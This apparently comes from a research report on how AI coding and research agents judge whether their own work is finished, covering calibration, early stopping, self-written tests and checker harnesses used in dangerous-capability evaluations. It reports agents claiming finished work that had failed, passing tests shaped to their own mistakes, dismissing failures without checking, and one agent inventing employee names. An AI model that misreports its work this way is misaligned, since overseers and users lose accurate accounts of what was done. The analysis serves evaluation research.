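An agent is well calibrated if its estimates match how often it succeeds, so that about 70% of the runs it rates at 70% are successes. It discriminates well if it rates successes above failures. Suppose two agents each make ten runs, of which four succeed:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for each of the 4 successes | 40% | 95% |
| Estimate for each of the 6 failures | 40% | 85% |
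| Average estimate | 40% | 89% |
| Actual success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.53 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

AUROC here measures how often a success gets a higher estimate than a failure, with ties counting half. To calculate the expected calibration error, an evaluator groups similar estimates, finds the gap between the average estimate and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of runs in each group. Agent B's gaps are 5 percentage points for four runs and 85 for six, which gives an error of 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.53.

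Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for deciding when to stop. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any agent that always reports its average success rate. Agent B is very overconfident, but if an evaluator told it to stop only when its estimate was 90% or higher, it would stop exactly when its work had succeeded.

### Results for the three models

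The table gives the results for estimates made before and after the work. The average estimates are percentages.

| Model (success rate) | Estimate made | Average estimate | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| | After | 73 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| | After, bug-finding | 61 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
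| | After | 77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| | After, bug-finding | 62 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| | After | 61 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| | After, bug-finding | 47 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

All three models were overconfident every time. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had given their true overall success rate for every task. For Claude, this would have produced a mean squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.26 for its best estimates.

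For all three models, the estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review did, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the agent beforehand estimated a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. After seeing the change, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

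None of these differences is statistically significant. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% interval 0.50–0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46–0.70), while Claude's was 0.64 (0.49–0.78) before and 0.55 (0.42–0.67) after. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three differences point the same way, but by chance alone, three independent differences would do so a quarter of the time. Gemini's difference is especially weak evidence because Gemini estimated about a 99% chance of success for nearly every task beforehand.

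In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran a similar test with ten older models on 499 easier tasks, in which the working agent itself estimated its chance of success after every action. Every model was again overconfident. But for four of the ten, estimates made after submitting the work separated successes from failures significantly better than estimates made at the first step, so the advantage of early estimates probably isn't general.

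Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points for failures and 11 for successes, so the request made it more pessimistic about everything rather than about faulty work in particular. Kaddour and colleagues improved GPT's calibration much more by using the known outcomes to fit a curve that converted its ordinary estimates into probabilities. This reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 but did not improve discrimination.

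For Gemini and Claude, the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates more for failures (18 and 16 points) than for successes (5 and 8 points), but these differences weren't significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line addition to a library catalogue an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the new field and gave it 25%, and the change did fail. The bug-finding review cost about twice as much as the ordinary one.

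Estimates made during a run fell as it went on, from 58% to 17% for Claude and from 67% to 47% for GPT. They fell about equally in successful and failed runs, though Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models instead grew more confident as they worked. The prompts may explain the difference, because Kaddour and colleagues told the observer to look for signs of confusion.

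### Turning an estimate into a stopping rule

The simplest rule is to declare the work done once the estimate reaches a threshold. Suppose an agent produces 100 results, of which 50 are correct. It rates 20 results at each of five levels (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) and is perfectly calibrated, so the numbers correct at each level are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. A second agent ranks the same results in the same order but is overconfident. Its estimates are 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, each halfway between the first agent's estimate and 100%.

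The table counts the faulty results that each agent accepts (false completions) and the correct ones that it doesn't (missed completions).

| Threshold for "done" | Calibrated: false | Calibrated: missed | Overconfident: false | Overconfident: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 40% | 18 | 8 | 50 | 0 |
| 60% | 8 | 18 | 32 | 2 |
| 80% | 2 | 32 | 8 | 18 |
| 90% | 2 | 32 | 2 | 32 |

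Raising the threshold reduces false completions but increases missed ones. At the same threshold, the overconfident agent makes more false completions than the calibrated agent and misses fewer correct results. With a suitably adjusted threshold, it does no worse overall, because a threshold of 80% for the overconfident agent gives the same outcome as 60% for the calibrated one.

Calibration matters when someone sets the threshold from the costs of the two errors. If a false completion costs F and a missed one costs M, an agent that believes the work is correct with probability p should stop when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

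p > F / (F + M).

If a false completion counts four times as much as a missed one, the threshold is 80%. When both agents use this threshold, the calibrated agent's errors total 2 × 4 + 32 = 40 units and the overconfident agent's total 8 × 4 + 18 = 50.

Both agents in this example have an AUROC of 0.82, far above anything Kaddour and colleagues measured. With an AUROC near 0.5, raising the threshold rejects correct and faulty work at about the same rate, so halving the false completions would also mean rejecting about half of the correct results. In their data, a threshold of 70% would have accepted 72% of the faulty changes after an ordinary review and 45% after a bug-finding one. For GPT, switching to the bug-finding review had much the same effect as raising the threshold by 11 or 12 points.

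Experience can also change an agent's threshold for accepting work without improving its judgment. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding jobs with even odds of success, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the jobs, which was the right share, and made a profit. However, it had not become better at telling which jobs it would complete, and its estimates of success were still too high.

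The counts in the table don't translate directly into a persistence rate, e, or a recognition rate, r. An agent that rejects a correct result can check it again later, and loses the success only if it breaks the work or runs out of budget. But repeated checking also makes false completions more likely. At a threshold of 60%, the calibrated agent accepts 8 of 50 faulty results, or 16%. If it checked unfinished work five times and its errors were independent, it would wrongly stop 58% of the time. An agent's errors on the same work are probably correlated, which would make the true figure lower.

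Agents' estimates can discriminate better between success and failure. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) bases its estimates on earlier runs and reaches an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified, the set that Barkan and colleagues used. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to predict the final outcome at every step, and *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tries to detect success from the model's internal activity. Weak discrimination in a prompted agent is therefore poor evidence of how well a determined developer could get the same model to discriminate.

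### Tests that the agent writes itself

Unlike the reviewers in Kaddour's experiment, a working agent can run the code. Whether this helps depends on where the tests come from.

Research on self-correction has cast doubt on the idea that language models find checking work easier than doing it. According to Kaddour and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models often got worse at reasoning problems when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback, and Stechly and colleagues found the same for planning. Those models are long out of date, but studies of current coding agents have found a related problem with tests.

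In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, without seeing hidden test results between stages. The agent's own last test passed in 74% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The agent's last test passed in about 77% of the stages that succeeded and 70% of those that failed. As a predictor of success, it therefore had an AUROC of about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

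The hidden tests were reasonable. Wang and colleagues examined 60 failed stages where the agent had tested every stated requirement and passed. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the agent got wrong. In the rest, the correct behaviour followed from the specification or the existing code.

This is probably because the agent writes the test from the same understanding of the task as the code. If it has misread the specification, the test contains the same mistake, and passing it makes the agent more confident. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes an agent on Qwen 3.8 Max that was building a mail server. The agent reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written, although the official standard was in its workspace.

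A test can also be too weak to detect the problem. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of an agent that is fixing how a program formats dates for different countries and writes a test that checks that the output is text. The test passes, but it would have passed before the fix too. They recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while fixing bugs and repeated them on the original faulty code. Of the passing checks that they could compare, 46% also passed on the faulty code. In 24% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a fix without any passing check that distinguished the fixed code from the original.

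More testing doesn't solve this. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them for 97.6%. Prompting four models to write more or fewer tests didn't significantly change how many tasks they solved. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 submitted its work after its own test loop had shown 34,212 passes and no failures. The official tests rejected the work, partly because they included cases that should produce an error, which the agent's loop had silently accepted.

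Agents also discount failing tests. In FeatureArc, they dismissed 321 of 367 final test failures as unrelated to their work or present before it, but had checked this on the earlier code in only 23 cases. They may often have been right, since 45% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests. An agent that knows its own tests are unreliable has some reason to ignore them, but then it has little other evidence for deciding whether its work succeeded.

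Errors from earlier stages are the hardest for agents to notice. After a failed stage, agents missed the earlier error in 95% of the following stages. When their last test passed in one of these stages, the work also passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. A passing test is therefore least reliable after an earlier stage has failed, and an evaluator who starts every stage trial from correct earlier work never sees this.

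### What the newest agents report

Zeng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 69 programming projects of 5 to 15 steps, each with a budget of two to four hours. Agents reported that a step was complete, with no known problems, for 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of the steps they failed. Of the steps they reported this way, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of all steps.

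Individual models differed widely from this average. For Claude Opus 5.5, 26% of these reports were wrong, while 43% of all its steps failed. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%. Opus 5.5 also named specific gaps in 68% of its failed steps, while no model outside the Claude family did so in more than 37%. A single failed check fails the whole step, so some of the wrong reports described work that was nearly finished.

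In 26% of failed steps, the agent reported a missing feature or failing check and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. These aren't false completions, because the agent had identified the work as unfinished. A more accurate estimate of success would not have helped unless the agent had also been more likely to keep working.

### When an outside test helps

A test is independent of the agent's mistakes if the expected answer comes from somewhere other than the agent's reading of the task. Zeng and colleagues found that using such tests was the main difference between successful and failed runs at the same step. On a project to build encryption software, a successful agent on Claude Opus 5.5 assembled a public test suite from packages on its machine and fixed the bugs the tests exposed. In another project, an agent on GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component without being asked, which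 changed how the program handled two web requests. A successful agent made the same upgrade, but compared the program with the original, noticed the difference and undid it. These are individual cases, and the agents that looked for outside tests may also have been better in other ways.

An outside test must also cover the faulty part of the work to reveal the error. In the encryption project, an agent on Gemini 4 Argon that failed had tested its work only against OpenSSL, an independent program. In a web page layout project, an agent on Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but still failed, because only 2 public tests covered a feature that 22 hidden tests covered.

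Having another program write the tests is of limited help. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an experiment in which a separate tool generated tests for 449 tasks. Of the changes that passed the generated tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the withheld tests. The tool worked from a description of the same problem and could misread it in the same way as the models.

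Running the agent's test on the original code is an easy way to catch tests that pass even without the fix. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), some repair programs already keep a test only if it fails before the fix, although it may fail for a reason unrelated to the reported bug. After each passing check, Xu and Wu told agents whether the check also passed on the original code. Of these agents' runs, 14% ended without any useful evidence, compared with 21% for agents that got only a general reminder to examine their tests. But the two groups fixed nearly the same share of bugs (67% and 66%), so about a third of the runs still failed despite the better tests.

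## Taking the decision to stop away from the agent

Since agents judge their own work poorly, developers have tried other ways to decide when the work is over, such as a time limit, a checklist or a second model. In 2025, OpenAI researchers removed agents' option to finish early and changed their prompts at the same time. One model's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while another's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Anthropic has since built checklists and checking models into its tools for long coding projects, but it has published only observations about them, not success rates.

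### Two harnesses for replicating research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The agent submits its own code and a script that runs all of it. The evaluators run the script on a fresh machine, and a language model grades the outcome against a list of requirements that the agent never sees. The 20 lists contain 8,316 requirements in total, and the score is the weighted share the agent meets.

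In the first harness, BasicAgent, a run lasted until the agent called a tool to end it or 12 hours had passed. In preliminary tests, models often ended the task very quickly, and o1 tended to attempt the whole job in a single message. To discourage early endings, Starace and colleagues presented the usual "submit" tool as an "end task" tool that the agent should call only when it was completely finished.

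This didn't solve the problem. Starace and colleagues read several of the logs and saw that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early. They give no count, so we can't compare the rate with other studies.

The paper's main text and appendix also give different accounts of why the agents stopped early. According to the main text, the agents claimed either that they had finished the whole replication or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. According to the appendix, they mostly claimed that their instructions asked for only a partial replication. Only the claim to have finished everything is clearly a false completion. An agent that thinks it has to replicate only half the paper may judge its progress correctly and still stop too soon, so better self-assessment wouldn't help.

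The second harness, IterativeAgent, had no tool for ending the task, so every run used all the available time. It also had a different system prompt, and each call prompted the model for only the next step towards replicating the paper. Starace and colleagues ran three of the six models in IterativeAgent. The scores are percentages.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Papers with a higher score in IterativeAgent |
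|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 | 6 of 20 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | not tested | |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | not tested | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 | not tested | |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 | 18 of 20 |

The gain for o1 is unlikely to be chance, since its average score rose on every paper, though by only 0.2 points on one. The gain for o3-mini is less evenly spread, and more than a third of it comes from a single paper, on which the model's score rose from 2% to 46%.

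### Why the difference doesn't measure early stopping

If the option to finish had been the only difference between the harnesses, dividing the first score by the second would give a rough persistence rate, e. The result is 0.54 for o1, 0.31 for o3-mini and 1.30 for Claude. A persistence rate can't be higher than 1, so something else must have affected Claude's score.

The obvious explanation is the prompt, which Starace and colleagues think suited OpenAI's models better than Claude. They suspect that Claude would have beaten o1's 24.4% if BasicAgent had been changed only to remove the option to finish, but they didn't test this. Alternatively, Claude may often have stopped at about the right time in BasicAgent, and damaged good work when it was made to continue. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

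Separating the two changes would take four sets of runs, using the old and new prompts, each with and without the option to finish. Even then the effects would overlap, because Starace and colleagues found that asking for one step at a time by itself made early finishing much less likely. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a public reimplementation, doesn't separate the two changes either, because its iterative agent both lacks a submit tool and gets a different prompt for continuing.

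The scores for the three kinds of requirement show what the agents did with the extra time. The first kind is met if the code looks like a correct implementation, the second if the code ran, and the third if the results matched the paper's. Each cell gives the percentage score with BasicAgent, then with IterativeAgent.

| Model | Code looks right | Code ran | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 19.5 → 43.3 | 5.7 → 4.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
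| o3-mini | 5.1 → 16.4 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4 → 27.5 | 1.8 → 1.1 | 0.7 → 0.9 |

The whole gain is in the first column. The agents wrote more code that looked right to the grader, but they did not get more code to run or reproduce more results. If the milestone had been "reproduce one of the paper's results", stopping early would have made almost no difference to o1's success rate, because o1 would not have reached the milestone within 12 hours anyway.

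More time helped only a little. In a 36-hour run, o1 scored 26.0% overall and 1.4% on matching results. On the four papers where Starace and colleagues tracked its progress, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. Machine-learning PhDs and PhD students kept improving for much longer. After 48 hours they had reached 41.4% on three papers, counting the best of three attempts at each, compared with 26.6% for o1. An agent that can't stop still has to work out what is missing from its work, which a time limit doesn't help it do.

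### Checklists for projects that outlast one session

A checklist helps somewhat. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long running agents* deals with coding projects too long for one context window. The harness divides such a project into sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the earlier ones.

This arrangement produced its own kind of false completion. According to a summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, an agent starting a later session would see that much of the project existed and declare it finished. The files show the agent what has been built, but nothing in them marks what is still missing.

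Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session, called the "initializer", list the features to be built before any coding starts. This session also creates a progress log and a script that starts the software. Each feature on the list has testing steps and a "passes" field, initially set to false. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* reports that the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 entries. Every later session makes some progress and updates the records. An agent that opens the project halfway through can therefore see that work remains, because, say, 120 entries are still marked false.

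The agent still decides when to change an entry to "true". The list replaces one large judgment with 200 small ones, and according to the same summary, agents often marked features as complete without testing them the way a user would use them. If an agent wrongly passes 1 feature in 100 and its errors are independent, the chance that all 200 entries are right is 13%.

Whether that matters depends on the task. A website with two broken features is much closer to finished than one abandoned halfway, so the list has probably prevented the worse error. But in a task where every step depends on the previous one, a single wrong entry can make the whole run fail. The list also doesn't help the agent remember anything the first session left out.

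### A second agent to check the work

In a 2026 post about building whole applications, an engineer at Anthropic reports that some models start wrapping up when they believe they are close to the limit of their context window, a habit the engineer calls "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that summarizing the earlier conversation to free up space wasn't enough. The harness had to clear the window and hand the work over to a fresh agent with written notes.

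This cause of early stopping is unrelated to the quality of the work. An evaluator whose stage trials fit comfortably in the context window would never see it, and would overestimate how well the same model does in a long run.

The second problem is that agents praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. The engineer therefore split the job between three agents. A planner turned a short request into a full specification, a builder wrote the software one feature at a time, and a checker tested it by clicking through the running program like a user. Before each feature, the builder and the checker agreed in writing on what "done" would mean. One agreement had 27 criteria. The builder had to revise any work that fell below a fixed threshold on any of the checker's four general standards, such as functionality or code quality.

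The checker wasn't reliable at first. It would find a real fault, conclude that the fault didn't matter, and approve the work. It also tested superficially. Making it stricter took several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its instructions, but the engineer found this much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

To compare the two approaches, the engineer asked both a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and the three-agent harness to build a program for making simple video games. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters in its games didn't respond to any controls. The engineer could play the game in the harness's version. The harness cost more than 20 times as much, and its planner had expanded the request into 16 features, so the checker wasn't the only difference.

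All of this comes from one company's account of its own models, based on example runs that the engineer judged personally. The account is good evidence that these failures occur and that a checker can catch some of them, but it includes no estimate of how often either happens. It therefore can't be used to calculate how much a checker raises the persistence rate.

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes agents in everyday use that make changes across thousands of software components. The agents can't propose a change until a set of programs has formatted, built and tested the code. A language model then compares the change with the original request. Over thousands of sessions, this model rejected about a quarter of the changes, and the agent corrected its work in half of those cases.

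If every rejection was justified and every correction was real, the share of sessions ending in acceptable work rose from 75% to about 87%. Without the check, the agents would have had a persistence rate of about 0.86. Spotify hasn't evaluated its judge, so we don't know whether either assumption holds. The most common reason for a rejection was that the agent had done more than it was asked to, such as tidying up unrelated code. This differs from stopping early, although in both cases the agent wrongly treated its change as ready.

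### The goal command

Anthropic has since built a simpler check into Claude Code, its coding agent. The user sets a condition with the goal command, such as all the tests in a certain folder passing. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a small, fast model checks after each turn whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, Claude starts another turn instead of handing control back to the user. The goal ends when the checking model decides that the condition is met or impossible to meet, or when the user has to fix an error.

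The command can therefore affect both kinds of mistake. It sends the agent back to work after a premature "done", which should raise e, and it clears the goal once the condition is met, which may stop an agent from continuing needlessly. It can also cause a new kind of failure if the checking model wrongly classifies a difficult goal as impossible and ends a run that would have succeeded.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the checking model judges only what Claude has brought up in the conversation, and doesn't run commands or read files itself. It can detect a failing test if Claude ran the test. But if Claude reports a success that never happened, the checker has little evidence to test the claim against, and language models are poor at spotting such reports. Anthropic therefore advises users to say how Claude should prove that the condition holds, for instance by showing that a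 test command finished without errors, as VentureBeat reports.

Zeng and colleagues found that in 26% of failed steps, newer coding agents admitted that the work was unfinished and stopped anyway. Even a weak checking model should be able to send the agent back in these cases, but the agent wouldn't necessarily succeed, so 26% is closer to an upper limit on the easy gains than an estimate of them. In another 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that everything was done, and a checker that reads only the conversation would probably accept many of these reports.

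Neither Anthropic's documentation nor VentureBeat compares success rates with and without the command, though that comparison would be fairly easy to run. VentureBeat quotes Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr, who points out that two leading AI companies released the same command within days of each other but disagreed about "who gets to declare 'done.'" According to VentureBeat, OpenAI leaves that decision to the working model unless the user adds a separate evaluator.

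### How often agents stop too early or too late

Figures for how often these errors occur are hard to find. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures into ten kinds, including premature termination, where the agent stops before the task is complete, and termination miss, where it carries on afterwards. The paper's dataset contains 303 failed runs, each labelled with one of the ten kinds.

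Bi and colleagues started from successful runs and inserted the failures themselves, in roughly equal numbers of each kind, so those labels can't be used to estimate how often each failure occurs naturally. About a tenth of the 303 runs end too early because the researchers chose that proportion.

Their definitions of premature termination and termination miss also differ from false and missed completion. To detect premature termination, their tool checks whether the final output contains everything the instructions required, which can include labelled parts such as an explanation or a statement of confidence. An agent that solved the problem but left out its confidence could therefore count as having stopped too early. To detect termination miss, the tool checks for any activity after the agent's final answer. An agent that creates a working wallet, never mentions it and then overwrites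 it has missed a completion, but this isn't a termination miss because the agent hadn't yet given a final answer.

Collecting real failures and having a model label them wouldn't be a quick way to learn how common each kind is. When Bi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 to name the kind of failure in their dataset, the models were right only 18–21% of the time. Their own tool, which breaks each run into steps and checks separately for each kind of failure, reached 42–46%, counting an answer as correct if any of the kinds it suggested matched. A frequency table based on labels like these would mostly reflect which labels the model tends to choose.

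Human labels have a different problem because a run can go wrong more than once. Bi and colleagues discuss one of 184 runs labelled by people, in which an agent searched the web for information about television series. The annotators marked the fourth step as the mistake because the agent had looked at a page of search results without extracting anything useful. Much later, the agent got stuck clicking on the same page repeatedly, and finally a content filter triggered an error that stopped the run. The run could count as a poor search, a loop or an interruption, depending on whether the annotator looks for the first error, the most damaging one or the last.

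The most usable counts come from studies that record where the agent was when it stopped, and they vary widely. One navigation agent stopped too early in about a third of all its episodes. In VIGIL, the household benchmark, the share of finished tasks that the agent didn't report ranged from under 1% to about half, depending on the model. These percentages have different denominators, and the harnesses and step budgets also differ. There is no general rate of early or late stopping to use in an estimate, so evaluators have to measure it for each agent and task.

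### What a low rate says about the model

The PaperBench scores make it difficult to argue that a model is unable to do something. A developer who had tested o1 only in BasicAgent would have reported a score of 13.2%, while one who used a different prompt and one fewer tool would have reported 24.4%. Starace and colleagues warn that their results are a starting point and don't show the upper limit of what the models can do.

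A low persistence or recognition rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness. It can't support a claim about the model alone if someone else could raise the rate with a little work. Suppose a task has three stages like the invented wallet example, each with an attainment rate of 0.5 and a conversion rate of 0.72. An agent working alone completes the task in (0.5 × 0.72)³, or 4.7%, of runs. If a checker raises the conversion rate to 0.95, the agent completes it in (0.5 × 0.95)³, or 10.7%, of runs. The checker more than doubles the system's chance of finishing the task without changing the model's ability to do each stage.

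The work needed to raise the rate varies. Removing a tool and rewriting a prompt might take an afternoon, while Anthropic's three-agent harness needed weeks or months of adjustment and cost far more to run. The goal command comes with the product and takes one line to type, so a developer who tests a model without it may be testing a weaker system than the one its customers use. How an upper bound should allow for this is a separate question, but an agent's tendency to stop too early is clearly a weak reason for calling a model safe.

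However, an evaluator who had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in IterativeAgent would have understated its score by about a quarter, even though that harness was meant to bring out more of a model's ability. A harness that checks the agent's decision to stop can also hinder the agent. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra recognized its goal much less often in the navigation harness that checked its stops, although that harness also allowed fewer steps.

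### When nobody can check whether the work is complete

One reply to this argument is that a harness can recognize completion for the agent only if it has a way to check it. Brownell makes a similar point about the goal command, which he thinks works best for tasks with a verifiable end, such as fixing a set of failing tests. He would leave the decision to stop to a person when the work needs judgment about design.

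Anthropic's experience partly supports him. In a later test, the engineer asked for a program for composing and mixing music. The checking agent found missing features, but Claude can't hear, so its feedback on how the music sounded was less useful. PaperBench also gives him some support, since its agents never saw the list of requirements. Without that list, a checker would have to work out for itself what a complete replication involves, which is much of what the agents struggled with.

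The same post contains evidence against the reply. The engineer first tried the builder and checker on website design, where there is no test to pass, and wrote four criteria covering qualities such as originality and craft. The checker's assessments improved over successive versions before levelling off, so a model could grade even matters of taste to some extent. But the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. In those runs the builder had kept working after reaching its best result, a missed completion that the checker failed to prevent. A harness that saved every version could at least have recovered the best one.

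For dangerous tasks, the reply holds for some stages but not others. A script can confirm that a wallet exists, that a password works or that a program runs on another machine. It can't so easily confirm that a list of a company's new employees is genuine, and one of the agents tested by Kinniment and colleagues made up names when asked for such a list. A developer who wants to rely on a low recognition rate would have to show, for each stage, that anyone who might build a harness would find completion hard to check, even if they know more about the task than the evaluator.

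Newer models also need less of this support. Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early as its context filled, so the Anthropic engineer dropped the resets that Sonnet 4.5 had needed. With Opus 4.6, the builder worked for over two hours without the project being split into single features, and the engineer ran the checker once at the end instead of after every feature. On tasks the model could already do reliably, the checker was no longer necessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the general point that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and these go out of date as models improve. A persistence rate measured on last year's model goes out of date for the same reason.

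The checker was still useful on harder tasks. When Opus 4.6 built the music program, it handed it over with several features that appeared on the screen but didn't work. The user couldn't drag a clip along the timeline, and the record button still didn't record anything after a round of corrections. The engineer thinks that as models improve, a task has to be harder before a checker helps, so this threshold always lies near the limit of what the current model can do alone. Inability arguments are about tasks at or beyond that limit, where testing a model without a checker is most likely to understate its capability.

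## How to measure recognition in a stage trial

Persistence and recognition rates depend on the harness, so an evaluator has to measure them in that harness. Ordinary stage trials rarely measure either rate separately. The same ten runs can give a success rate of 30%, 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on what ends the trial and what the agent learns during it.

### Ten runs, scored in different ways

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at the milestone "create a wallet". The last column shows what would happen if the agent had to keep working after saying "done" too early.

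| Runs | What the agent does | If it had to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Creates the wallet, recognizes this and declares the stage complete | |
| 4 | Creates the wallet, doesn't notice and overwrites it | |
| 5–7 | Declares the stage complete too early | Would create the wallet and recognize it |
| 8 | Declares the stage complete too early | Would create the wallet, then overwrite it |
| 9 | Declares the stage complete too early | Would never create a wallet |
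| 10 | Runs out of budget without creating a wallet | |

Eight of the ten runs would reach the milestone, so the attainment rate, a, is 0.8. In four of those eight, the agent declares the stage complete too early, so the persistence rate, e, is 0.5. It recognizes the wallet in three of the other four, so the recognition rate, r, is 0.75.

| What ends the trial and what the agent is told | Successful runs | Score | What the score measures |
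|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator ends it | 1–8 | 8/10 | a |
| The agent ends it, and the evaluator grades it once | 1–3 | 3/10 | a × e × r |
| The agent learns that a "done" was wrong and can try again | 1–3, 5–7 | 6/10 | a × r |
| The environment signals success, but the agent doesn't expect a signal | 1–4 | 4/10 | a × e |
| The environment signals success, and the agent knows to wait for the signal | 1–8 | 8/10 | a |

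The conversion rate, q, is the agent-ended score divided by the evaluator-ended score, or 3/8 here. We can use q to correct a success rate, but it doesn't show whether the agent tends to stop too early or fail to notice that it has succeeded.

With feedback, an early "done" no longer makes the run fail, so e doesn't affect the score. If attempts are unlimited, r can stop affecting it too, because an agent that submits after every command will be told when it has succeeded, even if it would never have noticed by itself. Runs 4 and 8 would then also count, and the score would rise to 8/10.

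Real agents' behavior would vary across the five designs. An agent that knows it has three attempts will probably submit earlier than one with a single attempt.

### Feedback and repeated submissions

Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, supports several of these designs. According to AISI's *ReAct Agent* documentation, Inspect's general-purpose agent works until it calls a submit tool. It gets one attempt by default. If the evaluator allows more, the task's scorer checks each submission, and the agent continues after a wrong one.

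The evaluator can also write the message that follows a wrong answer, or have a program generate it. A message saying only that the answer is incorrect lets the agent know it hasn't finished, while one that lists the failed checks also shows it what to fix. Readers therefore can't tell how much help the agent had from a report that it was given "three attempts".

Some harnesses end the run when a model stops using tools. But models sometimes say they are about to use a tool and then don't, and an evaluator could mistake this for a false completion. By default, Inspect prompts the model to continue, or to submit if it believes it has finished. This prevents accidental endings, but it also reminds the model to consider whether the task is complete.

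McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much feedback matters. They ran six models on five benchmarks and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In one condition, the agent learned whether each submission was correct (or, on a medical benchmark, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct submission ended the run. In the other, every submission, right or wrong, got the reply "Your answer has been saved". After each submission that didn't end the run, the agent also got a message inviting it to refine its answer or try a different approach.

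On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. The difference was smaller on two benchmarks where agents can run code. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On TerminalBench, they were 12.4 and 8.4, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This fits a broader finding in AISI's *More compute, more capability* that extra computing power helps most when agents can check their own work.

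McFadyen and colleagues write that the condition without feedback isolates a model's ability to judge when it has solved a task. Their main score doesn't measure that ability, because a run counted as solved if any submission was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one.

They also tried counting only the first or only the last submission. Success rates then fell on most benchmarks, especially the medical one, where models often reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. (This must refer to the last submission, since resubmitting did raise scores there.)

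The share of correct answers that remain in the last submission approximates a recognition rate, but it is probably too low because the agent kept getting messages that encouraged it to change its answer. An agent that was satisfied with its answer could end the run only by resubmitting the same answer until a second model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

### Flags in cybersecurity tests

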